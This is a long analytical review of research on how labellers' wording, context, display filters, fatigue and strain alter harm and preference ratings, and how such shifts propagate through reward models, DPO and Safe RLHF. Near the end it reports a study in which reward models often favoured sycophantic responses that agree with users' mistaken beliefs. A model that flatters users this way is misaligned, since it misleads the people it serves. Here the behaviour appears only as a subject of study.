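Two tests of the difference in mean harm ratings, 3.12 for the 60 people who recalled their experiences against 2.78 for the other 44, give very different impressions. Comparing all 1,040 ratings gives a p-value of about .00004, while comparing one average per person gives .029. The second is the better test because ratings from one person are not independent. Someone strict about the first post will probably be strict about the other nine. If $n$ people give $m$ ratings each, and two ratings from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the ratings carry about as much information as

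$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 1,040 ratings are worth about 371. If everyone gave all ten posts the same score, they would be worth only 104. The exercise also acted on people, not on individual ratings, so a developer needs to know whether it would have a similar effect on new people.

At that level the evidence is moderate. A randomly chosen person from the main version had about a 62% chance of giving higher average ratings than one from the control version. The study had two primary measures, and doubling the p-value to allow for this raises it to just above .05. The mix of topics does not explain the difference. A larger share of the main group rated the immigration posts, but the published averages imply that the control group found these about as harmful as the others.

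The change was mostly a shift in the mean towards "clearly harmful". "Clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%, while "not harmful" ratings fell from 23.2% to 17.3%. Their combined share grew only from 32.7% to 34.6%, which is little sign of the movement towards both ends of the scale that the researchers describe.

Ratings of the same post also became more varied, with average entropy rising from 1.88 to 2.05 bits (p = .011). Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and about 2.32 bits when all five answers are equally common. Like agreement statistics, it does not measure how extreme the ratings are.

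The mean rating for posts about gender barely changed, but the entropy of the ratings rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, which suggests that the exercise made some people harsher and others more lenient. The mean for posts about religion rose by 0.8 points, with little change in spread. These differences are tentative because each topic had only 6 to 10 posts.

Participants may also have guessed that the study was about sensitivity to harm and rated more harshly to be helpful. The researchers argue that this should have increased agreement, but agreement fell. That is somewhat reassuring, though ratings could also have become more varied if some participants tried harder to be helpful than others. Agreement did rise slightly for the immigration posts, which more than half of the participants rated.

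The written explanations give some evidence that the exercise changed how people read the posts, not just how they used the scale. Two coders examined 240 explanations from 24 people. After the exercise, 50.8% of explanations drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of political language, compared with 20.8% in the control version. The share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 40.8% to 12.5%. The exercise could have taught people what sort of explanation to write, but yes-or-no labels provide no comparable evidence.

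### Harm to oneself and harm to others

In the ratings of AI-generated images that Rastogi and colleagues studied, people gave lower scores when they judged harm to themselves. *Just a Strange Pic*, by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, reports the size of this gap for different groups on a scale from 0 to 4. The images, questions and some of the researchers overlap with the earlier work, so this is probably a further analysis of the same ratings rather than an independent replication.

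| Labellers | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |

Asking about harm to others raised the mean rating in every group. As in the earlier analysis, it also narrowed the gap between women and men, from 0.21 points to 0.08. People also agreed more on individual images when judging harm to others (0.658 versus 0.568 on the researchers' measure), although the paper's text states the reverse. People may have similar ideas of what upsets the public even if they differ in what upsets them.

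The same people answered both questions, so a general habit of using high or low numbers should affect both answers and cannot easily explain the gap. The two questions ask about different people, so the gap doesn't show that the wording made the images seem more harmful. Answering both questions about the same image may also have encouraged labellers to contrast them, which randomly assigning each labeller to one question would have avoided. The averages do not show whether ratings became more or less extreme.

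Wang and colleagues also found that labellers did not always answer the question in the instructions. Many commented on whether the text prompt was offensive, although they had been told to concentrate on the image. Some treated distorted faces as disturbing or as signs of pain, though the instructions did not mention image quality. Labellers given the same instructions can therefore rate different things.

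### Predicting what offends another group

Researchers can also ask raters what a particular group would find offensive. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings of 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said whether the comments offended them and predicted whether they would offend people with other political affiliations.

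Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting Democrats' or Independents' reactions than when reporting their own. Democrats agreed more only when predicting Independents' reactions. The higher agreement could come from a shared stereotype, since people can agree on a wrong prediction. Independents predicted each party's ratings more accurately than the opposing party did.

One comment accused Democrats of preparing to count abortions as Covid deaths. About 66% of Democrats found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans. Few people in each group rated any one comment, so this is only an illustration that the group an insult targets may not be the most offended by it.

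Pandita and colleagues measured how much people's answers agreed, so their results do not show whether people predicted more offence than they felt, whether answers became more extreme, or whether people used the labels differently. A developer who switches to a prediction question to get more consistent labels may be collecting labellers' assumptions about other people.

### Showing the conversation

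In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) collected 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. Some people judged the comments alone, while others also saw the title and image of the original post. The table shows the percentage of comments that at least two of the three labellers in each group called toxic. The men and women judged a different set of 500 comments than the political groups did.

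| Labellers | Comment only | With title and image |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Left-leaning | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Centrist | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Right-leaning | 10.2% | 4.8% |

Context raised the share of toxic verdicts in every group except the right-leaning one, where the share fell by more than half. Labellers also agreed less with each other when given context, and among men and women kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20. When Madhyastha and colleagues counted only confident labels from these two groups, context made almost no difference to the share of toxic verdicts, so most of the extra toxic verdicts probably came from labellers who were unsure.

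The experiment changed more than the amount of context. People who saw the title and image had to judge them together with the comment, so they could call the combination toxic because of the image even if they thought the comment was harmless. They also answered extra questions and earned six cents per item instead of three. The results can't show whether context changed how people understood the comment, gave them something else to object to, or changed their threshold for calling something toxic. The labels are yes-or-no, so they don't measure how extreme the judgments were.

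Another concern is that each percentage could have come from as few as 30 people, since each group supplied 1,500 labels in each version and nobody could label more than 50 comments. The tests compared comments, so they have the same problem as the item-level test in *Activating the Annotator*. The fall among right-leaning labellers could partly reflect which people happened to see the context.

The context labellers see can also include other people's reactions. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) mentions research by Cowan and Hodge in which people found speech in a public setting more offensive when someone argued back than when nobody responded. A labeller can learn from a reply, as from a visible score, that someone objected. A developer who hides colleagues' scores but shows the user's angry reply may therefore still be revealing another person's judgment.

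### Comparison with the effects of company

Dividing each shift by the range of its scale allows a rough comparison with the experiments on company.

| Change | Shift in the mean | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about harm to others instead of oneself | +0.14 to +0.39 | 3.5% to 9.8% |
| Recalling lived experience first | +0.34 | 8.5% |
| Jury deliberation on the mildest cases | −0.3 | 3.8% |
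| Jury deliberation on the most severe cases | +0.2 | 2.5% |
| Believing that a friend sees the same negative picture | +0.09 | 0.7% |

The materials differ too much to rank these effects exactly. The posts in the lived-experience experiment were deliberately ambiguous, which probably made their ratings unusually easy to influence, and the women viewing pictures rated their own feelings instead of harm. Deliberation also moved ratings of severe and mild cases in opposite directions, which none of the task changes clearly did. Even so, changing the rating form can evidently move average scores at least as far as a half-hour discussion does, and much further than the silent presence of other people appears to.

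Comparing labellers at home with labellers in an office could therefore mislead if the two groups used different forms. If the office team saw both questions on one screen and the home team saw them separately, the layout alone could make the office team look several points more lenient. A difference in layout could also cancel out a real effect of working around other people.

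## Evidence on distress, fatigue and protective displays

Some developers try to protect labellers by blurring images, removing their colour or rewording hateful text in the rating form. These changes can affect labellers' scores as well as their distress, but few studies measure both.

### Rewording hateful comments

*HateBuffer* (2025) comes closest to measuring both. The researchers built a system that paraphrases hateful comments before a moderator reads them. Eighty people played moderators for a fictional news platform, some with the system and a control group without it.

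People who used the system rated the comments as significantly less hateful, but their questionnaire scores for mood and fatigue afterwards were no better than the control group's. With only 80 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. In interviews, though, participants described the system as an effective buffer against absorbing the emotion in the comments and coming to see biased opinions as normal.

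Moderators were no less accurate with the system, and their recall, the share of hateful comments they caught, was slightly higher. This is surprising, since people who find comments less hateful should miss more of them. In the threshold model used for the layout experiments, one explanation is that moderators lower their threshold because they know the original was worse. Suppose a comment's perceived severity $\mu$ is 1 above the threshold $t$, so moderators catch it 84% of the time. If the paraphrase lowers $\mu$ by 0.3 but moderators lower $t$ by 0.4, they will catch it 86% of the time. Moderators may also treat the rewording as a hint, because if they can tell which comments the system altered, they know which ones it classified as hateful.

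### How softening an item changes its score

A labeller who is shown a paraphrase may rate the paraphrase correctly. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, labeller $j$ perceives the severity of item $i$ as $f_j(V_i)$. If the display replaces the item with a milder version $d(i)$, she perceives $f_j(V_{d(i)})$ instead. Her score is wrong only if the developer uses it as a rating of the original.

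Suppose that paraphrasing removes 30% of the severity of every comment. On a scale from 0 to 4, a comment that deserves a 4 gets a 2.8, and one that deserves a 1 gets a 0.7. Their mean falls from 2.5 to 1.75, and the extremity falls from 1.5 to 1.05. A developer who knew the percentage could reverse the change by dividing every score by 0.7.

Real paraphrases are unlikely to be so regular. Software can easily replace a slur, but it has little to soften in a politely worded argument that some group should lose the right to vote. If the rating of a comment with a slur drops from 3 to 1.5 and the rating of the argument drops only from 2.5 to 2.4, their order reverses. No single correction would restore the original order, and pairwise comparisons would have the same problem.

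Softening harmful text should distort yes-or-no policy labels less than severity scores, because a labeller can often recognize a threat without seeing its most upsetting words. *HateBuffer* is consistent with this, since severity ratings fell but accuracy did not.

### Blurred and grey images

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested six ways of showing images to online workers. One had no blur, and two had a fixed blur. The other three began with a strong blur. Workers could reduce it with a slider in one, remove it from small areas by clicking in another, and lift it temporarily by hovering the mouse over an area in the third. Each worker categorized nine images (three sexual, three graphic and three safe).

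| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who said such work would leave them emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40.0% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 points | 29.7% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points | 18.8% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36.4% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 points | 51.4% |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 points | 18.4% |

Accuracy fell as the fixed blur became stronger, but none of the three adjustable displays differed reliably in accuracy from the unblurred display. Completion times did not differ reliably either. Clicking itself seems to have been tiresome, since workers needed many clicks to see enough of an image.

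The emotional benefits are less certain. Compared with no blur, workers reported significantly less exhaustion with the hover display and significantly more positive mood with the slider. Negative mood hardly differed between displays. The percentages in the table imply groups of only about 30 to 38 people, with 7 of 38 feeling drained with the hover display and 12 of 30 with no blur. Das and colleagues compared five blurred displays on several measures of well-being, so one or two differences of this size could arise by chance.

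Accuracy here means choosing the right category for an image, and the researchers had already removed ambiguous images. A worker can see that a picture contains blood without knowing how bad the injury is. Adjustable blur also lets each worker decide how much of an image to look at, so one might score a whole corpse and another only its hand. Das and colleagues separately asked workers whether they would allow the image on Facebook, which is closer to a harm judgment, but the accuracy results use only the category.

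Das and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan at Google that tested similar displays with professional moderators. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then grey or blurred ones for another two. Positive mood rose among the 76 who saw grey images and fell among the 37 who saw blurred ones, who found the blur irritating. Neither display changed negative mood. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so expectations or a change in workload could also have affected how they felt.

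In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Takarangi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test at Flinders University. They randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 images in colour, in grey or with a fixed blur. Most of the images were disturbing, and participants decided whether each one broke rules modelled on Facebook's. Anxiety and negative mood rose and positive mood fell by similar amounts in all three groups.

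Participants then read neutral articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. People who had seen blurred images reported about 1.4 times as many of these intrusive memories as people who had seen unblurred ones, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.94 to 2.12, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Those who saw blurred images also said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the hidden details. That might explain why the blur did not help, though the experiment did not test this.

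In a second study, 365 people chose their own display. Seventy percent kept the ordinary images, and half of them mentioned wanting to make accurate decisions. Among people who chose grey images, 68% said the display had made the task less upsetting. Yet the mood and anxiety of people who chose a grey or blurred display changed no less than other participants' did. They may have been more sensitive to begin with, so only the first study compares the displays fairly. Still, a labeller's belief that a display helps appears to be weak evidence that it does.

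Lewitzka and colleagues also checked whether the displays changed decisions. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, people in the first study identified an average of 13.56 in colour, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 in grey. These averages are weak evidence about harder cases, because the researchers had excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong and had chosen images that people judged similarly in every format during earlier testing. Any effect of the displays would be more likely on the ten disputed images, which this check left out.

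In testing, Lewitzka and colleagues replaced images or adjusted the blur whenever people could not tell what they were looking at, which may also explain why blurring reduced accuracy much less in their study than in the earlier experiment. The detail people need to make a correct decision may be enough to upset them.

Besançon and colleagues found that most of the colour and artistic filters they tested made surgical photographs seem less repulsive, according to a summary by Lewitzka and colleagues. Participants saw both the filtered and unfiltered versions, so they may have guessed which one the researchers expected them to find milder. Even so, a filter strong enough to make a wound seem less repulsive could also lower the severity score raters give it.

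### Imagining a barrier

Labellers can also try to protect themselves without altering the item. Several guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice on 202 people who judged 32 images in a similar simulation. Half of them imagined the glass and received three reminders to keep doing so.

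Self-reported anxiety, on a scale from 6 to 24, rose by 4.7 points in the group that imagined the glass and 5.2 points in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Changes in positive and negative mood were also similar. The groups reported an average of 9.4 and 9.9 intrusive memories, respectively.

Among people who had intrusive memories, those who had imagined the glass described them as less vivid (4.8 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale), less unwanted and less intrusive. McDonough and colleagues compared eight such characteristics. After a standard correction for eight tests, the differences in vividness and unwantedness would remain statistically significant, but the difference in intrusiveness would not. The exercise may therefore have had a small benefit, though the researchers reasonably conclude that moderators should not rely on it.

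Participants' opinions were again a poor guide. Anxiety rose by 6.2 points among the 40 people who said the glass had helped and by 3.7 points among the 60 who did not. More sensitive people may have been more eager to believe that the glass protected them.

Imagining the glass does not change the item, so it could affect scores only by changing the labeller's state. McDonough and colleagues collected decisions about rule violations but compared the groups only on distress, so the trial does not show whether the exercise affected judgment. They also mention two other attempts to help moderators. Pictures of baby animals during breaks increased stress, and burnout stayed about the same during a three-month resilience programme.

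### Three students over ten weeks

Records of labelling over a longer period can show whether judgments change as people tire. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language. The students labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks. The software did not show them one another's labels.

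The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats all labels as equally likely by chance. If $P$ is the share of pairs of labels that match and $k$ is the number of possible labels, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

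Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement was closely related to the time between the first and last student's labels for the same tweet, which they call temporal simultaneity.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Labels count as simultaneous based on their timestamps, whether or not the students worked together. The researchers suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time are likely to have similar energy and to interpret doubtful cases alike. But the students typically spent between 9 and 20 seconds on a tweet, so to stay within a minute of one another they must have been at nearly the same point in the queue. Although nothing in the study shows that this happened, they may have arranged to work at the same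 time, perhaps in the same room, and talked about the tweets. A few shared remarks could produce very high agreement, even if the software hid the students' labels from one another.

The average gap between the first and last label on a tweet also grew, from less than a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the seventh. Assignments and tests were concentrated around the fifth batch, and the seventh overlapped with end-of-semester preparation. Because tiredness, deadlines, practice and gap length all changed together, it is impossible to tell from the overall figures which of them reduced agreement. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within one batch would be more informative.

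Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for "autopilot" labelling, in which a person repeats the same answer without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third.

Longer runs can have other causes, though. If tweets come in random order and a careful labeller gives label $i$ to a share $p_i$ of them, her average run length will be about

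$$L = \frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels in a row. If a batch contained 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets, the average would rise to 1.85 even if the student stayed just as attentive. It would also rise if a student started calling more negative tweets neutral. To identify autopilot, researchers would have to compare each run length with the length expected from that student's own labels in the batch.

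Speed was not a useful warning sign. The students worked faster over time, but most of the increase came before agreement fell sharply. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

With only three students, one student's decline could account for the whole fall in agreement. If two students still agreed on 94% of tweets and the third agreed with each of them on only 55%, the average would be 68%, the same as in the last batch. The study has no comparison group that worked under better conditions, and the researchers did not measure distress. Because a negative tweet is often harmless, the results also cannot show whether tired labellers rate harm more severely or more leniently.

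*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) found that choosing annotators by their mood and fatigue as well as their past accuracy reduced errors. However, the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua had programmed fatigue to make them less accurate, so the result is not evidence of how fatigue affects human raters.

### Repeated exposure

Desensitization means that someone reacts less strongly to material after repeated exposure. It could lower both labellers' distress and the harm scores they give, so when an experienced team becomes calmer, the same change may be making its ratings more lenient. Experience can also raise harm scores. A labeller who has read hundreds of racist posts may recognize a coded insult that she would once have called harmless.

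The display experiments are too short to test for desensitization. Workers saw nine images in the blurring experiment and 32 in the Flinders studies, and they worked for only minutes. Some participants in *HateBuffer* worried that biased opinions would come to seem normal, which is a form of desensitization, but their interviews do not measure it.

A fall in average scores over several months would not by itself show desensitization, because the items may have changed. Suppose a labeller's average falls from 2.4 in the first week to 2.0 in the tenth. If newly hired labellers rate the items from both weeks and score the later ones 0.3 points lower on average, the change in items accounts for all but 0.1 points of the fall. The labeller's better understanding of the guidelines could still account for the rest.

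Rastogi and colleagues used two questions, one about harm to the labeller and one about harm to others, which could help explain why harm ratings fall with repeated exposure. If exposure dulls a labeller's own reaction but she still remembers what upsets other people, her ratings of harm to herself should fall more than her ratings of harm to others. If both fall equally, a change in how she uses the scale or understands the rules becomes more likely.

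### Reports of suffering

McDonough and colleagues cite research in which moderators exposed to child sexual abuse material reported anger, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. Meta agreed to a $52 million settlement with moderators who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder on the job. Less extreme material can also be upsetting. Das and colleagues mention that people who labelled news articles for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, reported nightmares and feeling overwhelmed by negative news.

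These accounts do not show how common such harm is. Das and colleagues acknowledge that nobody really knows how many moderators have post-traumatic stress disorder. People who speak to journalists or join a lawsuit may have suffered more than their colleagues, while others may stay silent because they fear losing their jobs.

Working conditions also add to the strain of the content. Das and colleagues describe Washington Post reporting in which moderators said that constant accuracy checks put as much pressure on them as a quota. One site in Austin, Texas, had five counsellors for roughly 450 moderators. Protective displays would not address either problem. Access to these displays is also uneven, according to a 2026 survey of moderators cited by Lewitzka and colleagues.

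Working conditions can affect distress and scores differently. A confidentiality rule that stops labellers from discussing disturbing items may deprive them of support, but it also keeps their judgments more independent. Weekly meetings let the *HarmPot* annotators talk, with some risk that they would influence one another. The lower stress in Guilbeault and Centola's networks likewise came with a large change in how people classified the images.

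Strain could push harm scores in either direction. An upset labeller may find everything more threatening and score it higher, while a numb one may find everything milder and score it lower. An exhausted labeller may answer almost at random, which would mainly make her less consistent when she rated the same item again. If a team contained all three kinds of people, its average might hardly change. A claim that strain biases the preference data used to train models therefore needs evidence of a change in the judgments as well as in the labellers' health.

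A survey that found harsher scores among distressed labellers would not show that distress causes harsher scoring, because people who see more harm in the same material are likely both to score it more harshly and to be more upset by it. Following the same labellers through better and worse weeks would give stronger evidence, provided that they rated comparable items each time. Randomly assigning some of them to shorter shifts or longer breaks would be better still, because researchers could then rule out a worse batch of items as the cause of the strain.

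## How a shift in ratings reaches a trained model

A change in labellers' scores can cancel out before it reaches the model, or training can magnify it. Much depends on whether the developer uses the labels to compare outputs with one another or with a fixed limit.

Comparisons usually enter training through the Bradley-Terry rule, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If outputs A and B have severity scores $h_A$ and $h_B$, the probability that a labeller finds A more harmful, and so prefers B, is

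$$P(\text{prefers B}) = \sigma(h_A - h_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_A-h_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The table assumes a scale from 0 to 4 on which one point equals one unit in the formula.

| Change in the ratings | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Probability of preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both scores rise by 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
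| Scores move 1.5 times as far from the midpoint of 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

### Shifts and stretches

The equal rise cancels because only the difference matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that adding any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best model to train from them. Labellers could therefore be harsher about every response to a question on suicide than about every response to one on cooking without changing the trained model.

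A shift in ratings cancels out in a comparison only if it affects both outputs. Suppose a developer builds comparisons from separate scores. A labeller working alone gives A a 2.5, and a team that rates everything 0.4 points too high gives B a 2.7. Without that shift, B would have scored 2.3, so the comparison wrongly gives B the higher score. Having one person compare both outputs in one sitting avoids the problem.

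A stretch does change the trained model. In the standard method, which Rafailov and colleagues set out, the ideal model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from that earlier model. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the safer response by about 7, and a difference of 1.5 multiplies them by about 20. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.33 would have the same effect as this stretch, so a developer who adjusts $\beta$ after looking at the model's outputs might undo the stretch without knowing it was there.

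The mock juries stretched their punishment ratings by only about 14%, which would move the preference probability from 0.73 to 0.76. A stretch in written scores may also not change comparisons. If labellers working alongside others simply use bigger numbers for the same opinions, they should still prefer the same output in each pair.

### Fixed cutoffs

An equal shift in every score can still change which outputs are labeled harmful when a developer compares each score with a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, a rise from 2.8 to 3.1 changes an output's label from acceptable to harmful, even if every other score also rises by 0.3.

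*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with such a limit. Labellers marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and separately ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used the harm judgments to train a "cost model", which gives harmful responses a positive score $C(y)$ and harmless ones a negative score. The probability of a harmful label is modelled as $\sigma(C(y))$, so a response that 45% of labellers would call harmful should have a cost of about −0.2. If stricter conditions raise that share to 55%, the cost becomes about +0.2.

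The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below zero. When the average is too high, the method increases the weight on avoiding harm. If labellers became uniformly stricter, the model would become more cautious, even though they still ranked the responses in the same order. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable constant that could offset the shift, but a developer would have to know how large the shift was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also treats a cost above zero as harmful.

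### Labels from mixed conditions

Datasets usually combine labels from many conditions without recording the condition for each label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such unrecorded influences "hidden context". One of their examples is a labeller whose preferences vary with the day of the week.

Standard reward learning provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the alternatives. Fitting a model to numerical scores by least squares recovers the average score instead, which can give a different ranking. Suppose that 60% of labels come from rested labellers, who give A a severity of 2 and B a severity of 1.5. The rest come from upset labellers, who give A a 1 and B a 4. Labellers judge A more harmful in most comparisons, but B has the higher average score, 2.5 against 1.6. An unusual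 state that provokes strong reactions in a few labellers can therefore distort average scores more than comparisons, while a mild state that tips many close decisions can distort comparisons more.

### Why more labellers do not remove a shared bias

Developers often collect several labels per item so that individual errors average out. To see which errors do, write the score from labeller $j$ in group $g$ for item $i$ as

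$$S_{ijg} = V_i + b + c_g + e_{ij}$$

Here $V_i$ is the item's severity, $e_{ij}$ is the labeller's own error, $c_g$ is an error that one group shares, perhaps because its members had a bad week, and $b$ is a bias that affects the whole project. Adding labellers to the same group reduces the effect of $e_{ij}$, and adding groups reduces the effect of $c_g$, but neither reduces $b$.

The shared group error makes labels less informative than their number suggests, for the same reason as repeated ratings from one person in *Activating the Annotator*. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of any two labellers in a group, $n$ labellers count as

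$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. With a correlation of 0.2, ten labellers count as about 3.6. A hundred count as 4.8, and no number of labellers in that group can ever count as more than five, because the formula has a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

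Repeated ratings of the same item by one language model are an extreme case of correlated ratings. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Ratings from people who share an office should be much less alike than ten ratings from one model.

Bias is a separate problem from this loss of precision. If everyone rates an item 0.3 points too high, the average will be about 0.3 too high however many labellers there are, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure look more certain. This can occur even if the labellers' other errors are uncorrelated. Agreement statistics cannot reveal such a bias, so a project would need some labels collected under another condition to detect it.

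It is unclear how strongly labellers' errors are correlated in practice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry rule for human labels by assuming that labellers' biases are independent, but shared conditions could violate that assumption. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlated judgments of the same prompt caused almost no loss of precision on Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. This is only somewhat reassuring, because Arena users rarely judge the same prompt and do not work shifts together.

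### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give the most detailed proposal for how working conditions could affect a trained model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they argue that labellers under prolonged strain may come to prefer different responses, and that a reward model could learn the change. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure such an effect in labellers or in any model.

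Their version of the Bradley-Terry rule lets each response's score depend on the labeller's state $s$:

$$p_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)$$

If a share $f$ of the labels comes from people in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of preferring response $y$ by $\delta$, the probability across the whole dataset changes by $f\delta$. In one illustration, $f$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.15, so a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. The reward model then learns a difference of about 0.12 between two responses that should have had equal rewards.

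Training can enlarge this difference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3, so two responses that were equally likely before training would appear 77% and 23% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the split would be only 53 to 47. Correlation between labellers reduces the effective number of labellers but does not change the average shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, would count as about 48 independent ones.

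The values of $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are all assumptions. A state that makes every response seem worse by the same amount would have a $\delta$ of zero, because the shifts cancel. The hypothesis therefore holds only if strain makes labellers favour one kind of response over another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that this kind of response is emotionally intense support. It immediately acknowledges and unconditionally validates the user's feelings, mirrors their emotion and delays practical advice. They call the pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". Labellers might bring the strain from moderation work or develop it while comparing responses about abuse and self-harm. Most evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, and much less from preference ranking.

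Research on sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, supports the later steps of the argument. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had public reward models score 64 responses to each prompt that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A small bias in a reward model can evidently change behaviour, but the researchers did not trace the bias to the labellers' state.

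### Whether the predictions could fail

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. Each could turn out to be false.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Labellers prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Preferences stay stable or move the other way |
| The emotional pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness | It is as strong on neutral prompts |
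| Models trained with different labellers differ most on trauma-related prompts | They differ as much on neutral prompts |
| Affected models validate more and redirect less when users are distressed | Their balance matches that of other models |
| Affected models respond to ambiguous crisis messages with support more than with refusals | They refuse as often as other models |

Researchers could test the prediction about exposure directly on labellers, but they would need records that companies keep private. Even with those records, an association would not prove that exposure caused the change, because labellers with more exposure may have had different tasks.

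The other four concern the models' outputs, which have many possible causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with ordinary training for a warm tone, which they assume would make a model equally warm on every topic. This is a weak alternative, because a developer who deliberately trained a model to be tactful would want it to show more sympathy to a bereaved user than to someone asking about train times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that intentional design could explain differences between models, so finding the pattern would not show that strained labellers produced it.

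The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety situations, with at least five responses to each. One of its measures compares the number of validating sentences $V$ with the number that redirect the user to advice or resources, $R$:

$$\text{VRR} = \frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

A response with four validating sentences and one piece of advice scores 2.5. The plan sets its standards in advance, which makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. For example, automatic and human classifications must agree with a kappa above 0.6, and models must differ by more than 0.3 standard deviations in how strongly they react to distress.

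The pilot would compare three stages of one openly available model, Tulu 3 8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons generated for that model's training, so the pilot could show whether a model judge passes on an emotional style but would reveal little about tired human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that a negative result would not refute the broader hypothesis and that a positive one would not identify the cause.

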